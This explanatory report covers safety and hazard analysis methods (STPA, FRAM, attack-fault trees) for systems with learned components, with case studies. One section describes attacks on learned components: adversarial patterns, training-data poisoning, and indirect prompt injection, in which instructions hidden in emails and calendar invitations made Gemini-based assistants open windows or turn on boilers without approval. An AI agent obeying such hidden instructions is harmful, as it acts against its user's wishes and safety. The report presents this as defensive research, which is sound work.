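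Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting allowances but understood the usage figures less well. They report finding the same imbalance in other systems they have analysed with STPA. The outage also shows why it is useful to define a hazard as a state. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks, so there was ample time to correct it if somebody had been looking.

### Linked activities: FRAM

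STPA is harder to apply where nobody is clearly in charge of the process, such as when several departments each do part of a job. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel introduced FRAM in 2004 and set it out in a book in 2012. He observed that people and machines rarely do a job exactly the same way twice. Most of this variation is harmless, and some is necessary because people have to adapt to shortages and surprises. Occasionally, several ordinary variations coincide and reinforce one another until they cause an accident. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*.

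A FRAM analyst lists the activities that make up the work and describes each under six aspects, drawn as the corners of a hexagon. In the braking example, the entry for "detect pedestrians" could look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | In "detect pedestrians" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it works on | A new camera image and radar scan |
| Output | What the activity produces | A list of people and their positions |
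| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The cameras are correctly aligned |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | Processor time |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The confidence level a detection must reach |
| Time | When it must start or finish | Before the next image arrives |

The analyst links activities by matching the output of one to any of the other five aspects of another. The detector's list, for example, is an input to "choose braking force". A technician's adjustment of the cameras is a precondition for detection, so its effects may appear weeks later. The analyst then considers how each output could vary, usually in timing and precision, and how that would affect the next activity, which may pass the variation on, make it worse or absorb it.

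Variation can grow in this way if the detector shares its processor with the video program. A crowded street slows the detector and presents more situations that the car cannot resolve, so the car sends more requests to the assistant. Each request requires more video, which takes more processor time and delays the detector further. The delays can reinforce one another even when every program is within its own limits. Analysts could miss this loop in a diagram of commands and feedback because part of it runs through the shared processor.

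Engineers could give the detector its own processor, which would remove the connection. They could also have the controller compensate for the variation. If each list includes the time the cameras took the image, the controller can estimate how far the pedestrian has walked since.

Hollnagel and Rogier Woltjer used FRAM to re-examine the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed all 88 people on board off the coast of California in January 2000. The aircraft's tailplane moved on a large screw, and the nut around the screw had worn until its threads gave way. Mechanics were supposed to grease the screw regularly, but between 1987 and 1996 the airline lengthened the interval between greasings in several steps, from 500 flight hours to about 2,550. It also checked the wear less often. Regulators accepted the longer intervals.

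In FRAM terms, the output of the greasing activity had become later and less reliable, and the wear check should have compensated for that variation. With fewer checks, a missed or careless greasing had more time to do damage. An FMEA could have listed the worn nut, but an analyst looking only at the nut would have had little reason to examine how the two maintenance schedules affected each other.

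The analysts knew how the flight had ended, which made it much easier to pick out the variations that mattered. A FRAM diagram drawn before an accident may contain dozens of activities, each varying in several ways, and the basic method does not give the probability that any of these variations will coincide. FRAM is most useful for finding places where a delay or shortcut in one activity would affect others. Engineers need measurements or a simulation to find out how often that happens.

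### Applications to systems with learned components

STPA was built for aircraft and power stations, and it may not work for systems with learned components. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies it to three systems from medicine and creative work, each with a different kind of learned component. The first was an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, under development in the Netherlands, which used linear regression. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and the third generated images from text.

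The researchers followed the handbook and recorded where they had to interpret it. They found that the main concepts and steps applied with a few adaptations. One was to treat every potential type of harm as a valid subject for analysis, because people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator, whereas they agree that an aircraft crash is a loss. The researchers turned the results into a guideline called PHASE, intended for people without training in system safety, and revised its wording after four people tried an early draft.

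Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that build up from several minor problems, take social causes of harm into account, trace each harm to the people who can prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards. The sepsis system illustrates the third benefit. Doctors decide whether to treat a baby, partly using feedback from the learned component. If a doctor took the absence of a warning as proof that the baby was well, the hospital could change the display or the procedure, even if it could not change the model.

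The study shows that trained researchers can apply STPA to such systems. It provides less evidence that PHASE works better than other methods, because the researchers judged the benefits themselves and no other team analysed the same systems with another method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* has since applied STPA to the most capable general-purpose models, and other researchers have used it on robots.

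*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that would support patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Patients must hold a tiring position, and staff cannot support them because of the radiation. A safe design has to allow for patients who may be anxious or in pain and who will use the robot only once every three years, so it cannot depend on training them.

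The team first divided the examination into eight steps with the help of radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of people with spinal injuries. They then used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to consider what would happen if the robot left out a step, did it unprompted, too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They applied STPA only to people's actions, and kept the radiographer's errors separate from the patient's. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to a safe position.

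Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing. One of the original requirements was that the robot respond to the radiographer within a second. After the analysis, the team added that it must first confirm that the patient is ready and her posture is valid, because a fast response to a premature command could hurt her. They also required the X-ray to stay locked until the patient is ready and both she and the arms are still.

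The team revised all 19 original requirements and added eight. They attribute 13 of these 27 changes to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both, so neither analysis by itself would have produced the whole list. SHARD's higher count does not show that it is the better method, because it covered the technical faults while STPA covered only human actions.

The analysis has not yet shown that patients would be safer. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the examination and expert opinion, and graded the severity of hazards by judgement. Some of the new checks could also cause problems, because each pause for confirmation keeps the patient in an uncomfortable position for longer, which may make her more likely to move. Trials with users would have to establish whether the added checks are worth the extra time.

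### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, found many more, and cost much less. They add that in some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good kind of test because it checks an analysis against a real accident, but the handbook gives no figures for it and refers readers to workshop presentations.

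Google's first trial of STPA is often cited in the method's favour. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021 that two engineers worked on the trial part-time for five months and found defects that, if corrected earlier, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a useful result for a small amount of work, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about one company's systems, and it does not show what the engineers would have found with an FMEA. The count also leaves out any incidents that STPA would have missed.

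Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply the methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and measured how well the students identified software safety requirements, such as "the door must not open while the train is moving". STPA covered more distinct requirements than the other two methods, but people with little or no experience needed more time to carry it out.

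That result supports the claim that STPA finds more and contradicts the claim that it takes less effort, at least for beginners. It does not settle what would happen in industry, because twenty-one students are a small sample and an experienced engineer brings knowledge of past accidents to any method. Finding more requirements also does not necessarily make a system safer, since one missing rule about a moving train matters more than several about a warning light. The researchers counted software requirements, which STPA should be good at finding, and a count of worn parts might have favoured FMEA.

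Sulaman and colleagues reached a different result for a forward collision avoidance system, which is close to the braking example. They compared an FMEA of the system with an STPA they had published earlier, and the two methods produced similar findings. A comparison on one system cannot show that the methods are equally good in general. The order may also have mattered, because analysts who already know what an STPA found could look for the same problems in an FMEA, including ones they would otherwise have missed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the handbook's statement that STPA found many more scenarios in all the comparisons.

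The evidence favours using STPA on software and on the coordination between people and machines, alongside a method that examines parts, such as FMEA. A convincing comparison of the methods would give the same system to several independent teams for each method, then compare their findings with the accidents and near misses of the following years. It would also measure how much the findings of teams using the same method differ. If two STPA teams differ as much as an STPA team and an FMEA team, the choice of analysts matters at least as much as the choice of method.

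Analysts are likely to differ widely in how they model the same system. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Google reports that it was very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Participants struggled most with choosing the right level of detail. If an analyst draws the car's software as one box, they will not examine what passes between the detector and the controller, but drawing every program separately may leave too many commands to analyse. Google found that people needed time, practice and help from experts. Because every later step depends on the diagram, having a second analyst review it before the search for unsafe control actions begins would catch some of these problems with little effort.

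The effort varies with the scope. Google reports that its analyses of complex systems since the pilot have each taken engineer-weeks and have found hundreds of scenarios in total. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a set of slides about a programme to collect training material on generative AI, describes an analysis that took even less. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, which came to roughly 50 hours of work. The result was accurate but "not exhaustive", according to the slides. That may be enough for a training programme, where an overlooked problem wastes some employees' time, but it would be a poor standard for analysing a car.

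If the manufacturer retrains the detector every few weeks, the engineers do not necessarily have to repeat all this work each time. The braking controller still gives the same commands and receives the same kind of list, so most of the control structure and the unsafe control actions remain valid. The engineers do have to revisit the scenarios that depend on what the detector misses and how long it takes. They need a new analysis if an update changes the meaning of the list, for example by including people the detector predicts will appear from behind a van.

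Some researchers hope that language models will reduce the work further. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) observes that developers of products with machine learning seldom use STPA or FMEA, partly because the methods are labour-intensive and depend on experts. It proposes that language models carry out parts of a modified STPA, with people checking the critical steps. It is a position paper and does not measure the savings it expects.

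A language model can quickly combine each command with the four types of unsafe control action and suggest circumstances for each combination, including some combinations that a tired analyst might skip. But somebody still has to discard the duplicates and impossible cases, and checking 500 scenarios could take longer than writing 50. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer sees only what is on the list. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so asking several models may help less than it seems to. For a fair test, researchers could have experts write their own scenarios before seeing the model's, then count the serious hazards missing from each list and the hours that checking took.

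## How safety and security affect each other

An analyst writing loss scenarios for the driverless car also has to consider that someone may want its brakes to fail. An attacker can cause several failures at once that would almost never coincide by chance. Security measures can also hinder people trying to prevent an accident or recover from one.

### The four relations

Researchers usually distinguish four ways safety and security can affect each other. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) takes these from an earlier survey by Kriaa and colleagues and defines each more precisely.

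*Conditional dependence* means that safety requires security, or the reverse. A car cannot be safe if a stranger can rewrite its braking program, even if the manufacturer tested the original thoroughly. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives the example of ransomware in hospitals. Ransomware is software that locks a computer until the owner pays, and it can kill patients by shutting down essential systems.

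*Mutual reinforcement* means that a measure taken for safety also helps security, or the reverse. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fire prevention in a data centre, which protects both the building and the data. Kolb and colleagues point out that the help sometimes runs in only one direction, so the word "mutual" can mislead.

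When there is *independence*, neither affects the other. Explosion-proof equipment in a factory, for instance, makes no difference to a data thief.

*Antagonism* is a conflict between the two, and the standard example is the door lock that keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. In terms of probabilities,

P(trapped | locked) > P(trapped | unlocked), but
P(burgled | unlocked) > P(burgled | locked).

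Whichever state the owner chooses, one of the two losses becomes more likely. Kolb and colleagues also wrote the door's rules in Event-B, a language for proving properties of a design. The rules were that the door must open if there is a fire and stay shut if there is a burglar. The design could satisfy both only if fires and burglaries never happened at the same time. They rarely coincide by chance, but a burglar can create much the same situation by setting off the fire alarm.

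A door that needs a key from outside but opens from inside with a push bar avoids most of this conflict. Antagonism can therefore come from a particular design, and a better design may remove it.

Cars have similar conflicts. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors after rolling over, which helps rescuers but also thieves. They also warn that checking someone's identity before a safety-critical function starts will delay it. In the braking example, if the controller takes 50 milliseconds to verify that each list of people came from the detector, the car travels about 0.7 metres further before braking, which may be an acceptable trade-off.

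It is harder to decide what the controller should do when the check fails. If it ignores the list, it may miss a real pedestrian. If it brakes hard, anyone who can send it meaningless data can cause a sudden stop in traffic. *Are safety and security in industrial systems antagonistic or complementary issues?* lists false alarms among the sources of conflict in industrial plants, along with complicated procedures and too many barriers.

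### The 2021 Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for six or seven hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the capacity of its backbone network had cut all the connections between its data centres. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug.

The company's smaller sites run servers that direct the rest of the internet to Facebook. Each server withdraws from the internet if it cannot reach a data centre, because this usually means its own connection is bad. When the whole backbone was down, all the servers withdrew at once, and nobody could find Facebook even though the servers were still working.

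Engineers could not log in remotely to fix the problem because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. The outage had also broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but it had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to modify, even in person. Arranging secure access took extra time. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, employees were also locked out of their offices.

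Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, argued that much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. He may well be right, but he did not estimate how long the security measures had delayed the repair, so outsiders cannot check his judgement. Facebook had regularly run drills for losing a data centre or a whole region, but never for losing the entire backbone. Such a drill could have shown how long secure access would take without the usual tools.

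Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, analyse the outage with a *bowtie diagram*, which shows the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on either side represent ways to prevent the event or limit the damage. They conclude that a security response had disabled the remote access engineers needed for the repair. Facebook's account does not support this conclusion. The company attributed the loss of remote access to the network failure and said that security slowed the work on site.

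Arnaboldi and Aspinall find that analysts need the right-hand side of the diagram to represent antagonism, because safety and security measures may not conflict until the recovery. A fault tree ends at the unwanted event, so a fault tree for the outage could have included the faulty command and the bug in the audit program, but not the locked buildings.

### Attack-fault trees

An *attack tree* resembles a fault tree, but has an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it at the bottom. Computer scientists developed the method from fault trees in the 1990s. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga show in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* that the simplest forms of the two are mathematically equivalent. Both consist of AND and OR gates, and analysts find their minimal cut sets in the same way.

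An *attack-fault tree* combines accidental failures and deliberate attacks in one diagram. It can also include a gate for steps that must happen in a fixed order. For example, an intruder has to get into the manufacturer's network before altering an update there.

Suppose the car has a backup brake controller. Over a year, the main controller fails with probability 1 in 10,000 and the backup with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is

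1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malicious update disables both controllers. The analyst adds this event under an OR gate, next to the AND gate for the two chance failures. The total probability is about 1.001 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times the earlier figure.

Improving the backup so that it failed only once in 10,000 would reduce the total by less than 0.1 per cent, whereas halving the chance of the malicious update would cut it almost in half. The update acts like a shared cause in the beta-factor model, because it removes the benefit of having two controllers.

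An update can reach the whole fleet, whereas slush may cover the sensors of only a few cars. For a fleet of 100,000, the tree gives an average of ten cars a year losing both controllers. Nearly all of this average comes from one event that is unlikely in any given year but would disable all 100,000 cars. A regulator should not treat that risk as equivalent to ten separate breakdowns a year, even though the average is the same.

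Some cut sets contain both an attack and a chance failure. For example, a car loses its brakes if an intruder disables its main controller and its backup also fails. Steiner and Liggesmeyer, who combined the two kinds of event in one tree, argued that an attack is very unlikely to succeed if it also requires several improbable failures. This is reasonable for an attack on one car, but an intruder who disabled the main controller in 100,000 cars for a year could expect the backup to fail in about a hundred of them.

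### Why an attack is not a random failure

The 1 in 10,000 probability of a malicious update is the least reliable number in this calculation. A manufacturer can run thousands of brake controllers and count how many fail, but it can't count future attacks in a similar way. Budde and colleagues write that the probability of an attack is very hard to know, partly because the system may have vulnerabilities that its owners have not discovered. Unlike worn parts, attackers also respond to defences, so an intruder who finds the update system well protected may look for another way in.

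This affects how analysts calculate the probability for an OR gate. If either of two independent faults can disable the brakes, and their probabilities are 30 and 20 per cent, the combined probability is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06, or 44 per cent. If the two are instead ways to attack the car, and the attacker gets one attempt and chooses the more promising way, the probability is 30 per cent. An attacker who can fail unnoticed and then try the other way should have about a 44 per cent chance.

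Because probabilities are so uncertain, many analysts use the attacker's costs instead. At an OR gate the attacker pays only for the cheapest option, and at an AND gate the attacker pays for every step. If one step costs €3 and another €7, the OR gate costs €3 and the AND gate €10. Suppose it would cost an attacker €100,000 to subvert the car's updates and €60,000 to take over the link to the remote assistant. If the manufacturer doubles the cost of subverting the updates, the cheapest attack still costs €60,000.

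*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* argues against combining safety and security into a single measure. It presents a fast method for finding the *Pareto front*, which consists of the options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. With invented costs, and assuming that any attack on a single controller succeeds, the options in the braking example might be:

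| Attacker's action | Cost | Probability that the car loses both controllers |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1 in 10 million |
| Disable the main controller | €20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Disable the backup | €30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Send an update that disables both | €100,000 | 9 in 10 |

Three of the four options are on the front. The exception is disabling only the backup, because disabling the main controller costs less and is more likely to work. The attacker's best choice, and so the manufacturer's worst case, depends on the attacker's budget. The manufacturer can use the front to see how much protection it would have to add to make a serious attack too expensive for a given attacker.

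Cost models still treat the defences as fixed. In a *game model*, the defender also chooses, knowing that the attacker will respond. Suppose the manufacturer's security staff can watch either the update system or the remote assistants' link in any given week, and an attack succeeds only where they are not watching. An attack through the updates would cause 100 units of harm and one through the link 25. If the staff always watched the updates, an attacker would use the link and cause 25. They do better by choosing at random each week and watching the updates with probability p, where

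100(1 − p) = 25p.

This gives p = 0.8. The expected harm is then 20 whichever target the attacker chooses.

Attack trees with defences are equivalent to a class of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, according to a proof cited in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025). Real attackers may not fit that description. An extortionist wants money and may prefer that nobody gets hurt, while a vandal may not compare the options at all. Cost estimates are also uncertain, but a manufacturer can at least test them by paying specialists to try to break in.

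### What the joint models leave out

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods, or *formalisms*, for modelling safety and security together. Half combine fault trees with attack trees. Only five can express all four relations: attack-fault trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others), Boolean-driven Markov processes, and two languages for logical analysis, Event-B and Alloy. Engineers can use these two languages to discover that the rules for the door conflict, but not to decide how to balance the risk of fire against the risk of burglary, because neither gives probabilities.

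A *Boolean-driven Markov process* is a fault tree in which each bottom event has its own states, such as working and failed, and can switch between them over time. For the door, an analyst would define the states "locked" and "unlocked", then connect the danger from fire to "locked" and the danger from burglary to "unlocked". *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies the method to a pipeline and ranks safety risks from accidental and malicious causes.

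Simpler methods cannot represent some of these relations. One approach places an attack tree under each event in a fault tree, which shows how an attack could cause a fault but not how a fault could make an attack possible. Another mixes attacks and failures without distinguishing them, so engineers can use their existing fault-tree software but cannot see what security they would give up to gain safety.

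None of the 14 formalisms introduced a new construct for the interaction between safety and security, or a new measure of it. Their designers had merged existing methods, and Kolb and colleagues concluded that researchers still do not understand the interactions well. This supports Farahmand's complaint that researchers neglect the interaction. However, the lack of a special construct matters little if analysts can express the interaction with ordinary ones, as they can in a Bayesian network.

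A bigger problem is that researchers had carried out no large case studies of safety and security together, although they had done many of each separately. Most of the published examples were small illustrations, and the largest tree had 24 gates. A method that works for a door may become unmanageable for a car with hundreds of programs, where an analyst would first have to find out which requirements conflict.

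Newer models also include defences. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) describes a framework that combines failures, attacks and countermeasures in one tree, with case studies from electricity grids and aerospace. In the braking example, an analyst could add a check of the update's digital signature, which shows that the update came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. The tree should also include the possibility that the check wrongly rejects an urgent correction to the pedestrian detector, so that the analyst counts the harm the defence could do to safety as well as its benefit.

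*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review from ETH Zurich, covers 213 publications. It finds that researchers examine how security affects safety much more often than the reverse. They also concentrate on harmful relations between the two and pay little attention to measures that could help both.

The history of industrial systems may explain part of the first imbalance. Sun and colleagues note that most of these systems began as machines without network connections, so their engineers had safety analyses long before they had to worry about hackers. When engineers later connected the machines, they added security to the existing analysis. This makes it more natural to ask how a hacker could cause an accident than whether a safety measure could help a hacker. Yet sensors that monitor the safety of a power plant, for example, can give intruders more places to enter the network.

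Overlooking ways that safety and security support each other may waste money. If the car compares its camera and radar data, it can detect a broken camera and may also detect an attempt to deceive the camera alone. Separate safety and security teams could each reject this check as too expensive, even though the two benefits together would justify its cost.

### Starting from losses instead of threats

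Security teams often begin by asking who might attack the system, what skills those people have and which weaknesses they could use. They then put a barrier in the way of each attack. How well this works depends on how well the team predicts its attackers. A team that prepares for a foreign intelligence agency, for example, may overlook an employee with a valid password.

STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, starts from the losses. Its first three steps are the same as in ordinary STPA. In the fourth, analysts add deliberate acts to the loss scenarios.

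In the braking example, parked vans hid the pedestrian. An intruder could cause the same accident by deleting her from the detector's list. Even without knowing who the intruder is, the analyst can see that the controller should not rely on an empty list.

The Stuxnet attack, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, shows why this approach suits security. The malicious software changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. In STPA's terms, the operators had a wrong process model because the attackers had falsified their feedback. The pilots of the Tupolev in Moscow also had a wrong process model, although nobody had deceived them.

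STPA-Sec can also reveal problems that involve no attacker. Kolb and colleagues describe an owner who turns the lock while the door is open. The bolt then keeps the door from closing, so anyone can walk in. A list of threats would probably not include this case.

Supporters of STPA-Sec sometimes argue that the cause of a disruption hardly matters as long as the system can control its effects. This is a useful starting point, but the analysis should consider causes before it ends, because different causes can need different controls. If the detector crashes, a rule that slows the car when no list arrives will deal with the problem. The rule will not stop an intruder who sends a believable list with one person missing. For that, the controller needs a way to verify the sender, or a second source of information that the intruder does not control.

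Like ordinary STPA, the method gives no probabilities, so analysts still need people who know what attackers can do. Threat lists and cost models can help the analysts decide which scenarios to deal with first.

### Attacks on learned components

A learned component can be attacked in ways that do not work on an ordinary program. For example, an attacker can use a sticker or printed pattern that a person would ignore to make a neural network miss an object or mistake it for something else. The attacker does not need to break into the car, and checking signatures does not help, because the detector itself sent the incorrect list of objects. A second detector offers limited protection, since a pattern that deceives one network often deceives others trained for the same task.

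The attacker can also *poison* the training data by adding or changing examples, so that the component learns a fault. The detector might work normally except when a pedestrian carries an object of a certain colour. The manufacturer's tests would probably not reveal this, because the manufacturer would have no reason to include that object often. If two detectors learn from the same data, one poisoned batch can affect both, so the batch would be a shared cause in an attack-fault tree, like the malicious update. Frequent retraining gives the attacker more opportunities to poison the data.

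The third kind of attack affects *agents*, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. An agent may read emails, web pages or documents while it works. If somebody has hidden instructions in one of them, the model may follow those instructions as if they came from its user, because it receives both as text. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. (An attacker can also induce errors in the memory that stores a model, but that depends on the hardware.)

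An attack that fools a learned component in the laboratory may fail against a complete product. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks against commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function in a particular car, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent the system from recognising it at any point as the car approaches.

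In Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object. But memory does not protect against every attack, because a car that briefly recognises a false sign may remember that too. A manufacturer therefore has to test the whole system against both hidden and false objects, since a design that protects against one may make the car more vulnerable to the other.

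*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks on assistants based on Google's Gemini model, using instructions hidden in ordinary items such as emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. In some of the 14 scenarios, the assistant operated home devices without the user's approval, for instance by opening a window or turning on a boiler. The devices obeyed valid commands from an assistant that had permission to give them, so an FMEA of the window motor or the boiler would have found nothing wrong.

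These demonstrations by researchers show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them. Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks, and estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. These ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on measured accident rates. The researchers reported their findings to Google, which added protections.

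The braking example would have a similar weakness if the manufacturer replaced the human remote assistant with an agent that could read text in the car's video. Somebody could then put an instruction on a roadside sign. Training the agent to ignore such instructions would help, but the manufacturer could not be sure that the agent would always ignore them. A stronger protection would be to limit the agent's authority so that no reply from the operations centre can cancel braking for a detected pedestrian. The same limit would protect the pedestrian if a human assistant made a mistake.

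Under this rule, if the detector classifies a life-sized figure on an advertisement as a pedestrian, the car may stop in the road, and the operations centre will not be able to move it. If an ambulance were waiting behind the car, the manufacturer would face the problem of the locked door again. The manufacturer could let a person at the scene move the car at walking speed after checking that the road is clear, but would then have to stop thieves from using the same procedure.

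## How software and hardware affect each other

Engineers usually test a program on the assumption that the hardware will carry out every instruction correctly and on time. In a moving car, a processor can overheat, a camera can work loose and a memory chip can corrupt a stored value. Two working processors of different types can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation. Any of these can change what a pedestrian detector or braking controller does, even if the code contains no mistakes.

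Software affects hardware too. A demanding program heats the processor it runs on, and a new version of a program may handle the same hardware error worse than the old version did.

### Late results

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Once it starts braking, it needs v²/(2a) = 225/14, or about 16 metres, to stop. Each tenth of a second between sensing the pedestrian and braking adds 1.5 metres.

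With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car stops in 20.6 metres. Most processors slow down automatically when they get too hot, and if this doubles the delay to 0.6 seconds, the car needs 25.1 metres to stop. The detector still gives the same answer for each image, so its accuracy is unchanged. But if a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead, the car stops more than a metre short of her when the processor is cool and hits her at about 24 km/h when it is hot.

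A small slowdown can also cause a large delay. Suppose the camera delivers an image every 0.1 seconds and the detector normally takes 0.08 seconds to process it. If heat raises this to 0.12 seconds, the detector falls behind, and each image waits 0.02 seconds longer than the one before. Within 1.5 seconds, the backlog adds more than 0.3 seconds to the delay. Designers can prevent this by having the detector skip to the newest image, although it then examines fewer images of each pedestrian.

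A test in a cool laboratory would not reveal either problem. Engineers need to know the longest delay at the highest temperature and the heaviest load the car will meet. They can write that limit into a contract, which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold.

### Wrong data from sensors and memory

If a loose mounting lets the camera turn by one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears about 0.7 metres to one side. That may be enough for the system to calculate that a person standing in the car's lane is on the pavement. The image is still sharp and the detector still finds the person, so neither the camera nor the program reports a fault.

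Memory errors are less predictable. A computer stores each number as a row of zeros and ones, called bits, and a defect, electrical interference or a particle from space can flip one of them. The effect depends on which bit flips. Many neural networks store each *weight*, a number learned in training, in 16 bits, where one bit gives the sign, five give the scale and ten give the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which will hardly matter, but flipping the top scale bit changes it to 32,768.

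Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, deliberately caused such errors in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes a fall in accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, which is possible in some cloud services but would be harder in a car. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the owner had switched off *error correction*, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small memory errors. NVIDIA recommended switching it on, although this can slow machine-learning tasks by up to 10 per cent. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, researchers at the same university found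 in 2026 that error correction reduced the errors that attackers could cause on some cards but did not eliminate them.

### The Airbus A320 software recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancun to Newark on autopilot when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, and the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* summarises the NTSB's preliminary report on the incident.

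Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The affected computer, the ELAC, moves the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The European regulator, EASA, warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. It prohibited the L104 version of the computer and required airlines to install the earlier L103+ version.

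Airlines had to do this before each affected aircraft's next flight, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025). About 6,000 aircraft were affected. Most could receive a quick update in the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones needed more work, Kammel and Philip reported in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (2025). Three days after the announcement, Airbus said that most of the fleet was ready, according to TodoAlicante's *Airbus Resolves Issue Detected in A320 Family* (2025).

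The cause of the dive is uncertain, although the remedy came quickly. EASA called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Preliminary information in the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, indicates that the dive probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from another. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer. Their lawyers point out that the notice does not list solar radiation as a likely cause, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Solar radiation and the switch between computers are compatible explanations, because corrupted data in one computer could have caused the switch to the other.

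Both software versions are exposed to the same solar radiation, so if Airbus is right that radiation corrupted the data, the older version must have been better at preventing a corrupted value from reaching the elevators. Tom's Hardware's *Airbus orders immediate software fix for 6000 A320 jets* reported that Airbus was still investigating the exact sequence of failures when it ordered the change.

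An analysis of hardware faults may hold for one software version and not for the next. A car manufacturer that updates its braking controller should repeat the tests in which engineers corrupt the controller's data, even if the update has nothing to do with hardware. It should also keep an earlier version that it can reinstall quickly. Solar radiation is also a possible shared cause of faults, since it can affect several computers on one aircraft, and many aircraft, on the same day.

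### Silent data corruption

*Silent data corruption* is a hardware error that changes a computed result without any error signal. It often comes from a small chip defect that causes wrong results only at certain temperatures or under heavy load. Developers train the largest models on thousands of processors for weeks or months, so they encounter even rare defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two developers. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, though it could count only the cases it noticed. Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

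Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, running every operation in the same order so that any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. The worst machine got nearly 3 per cent of the values wrong in one kind of calculation, while three machines made no errors in that test. The errors often came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

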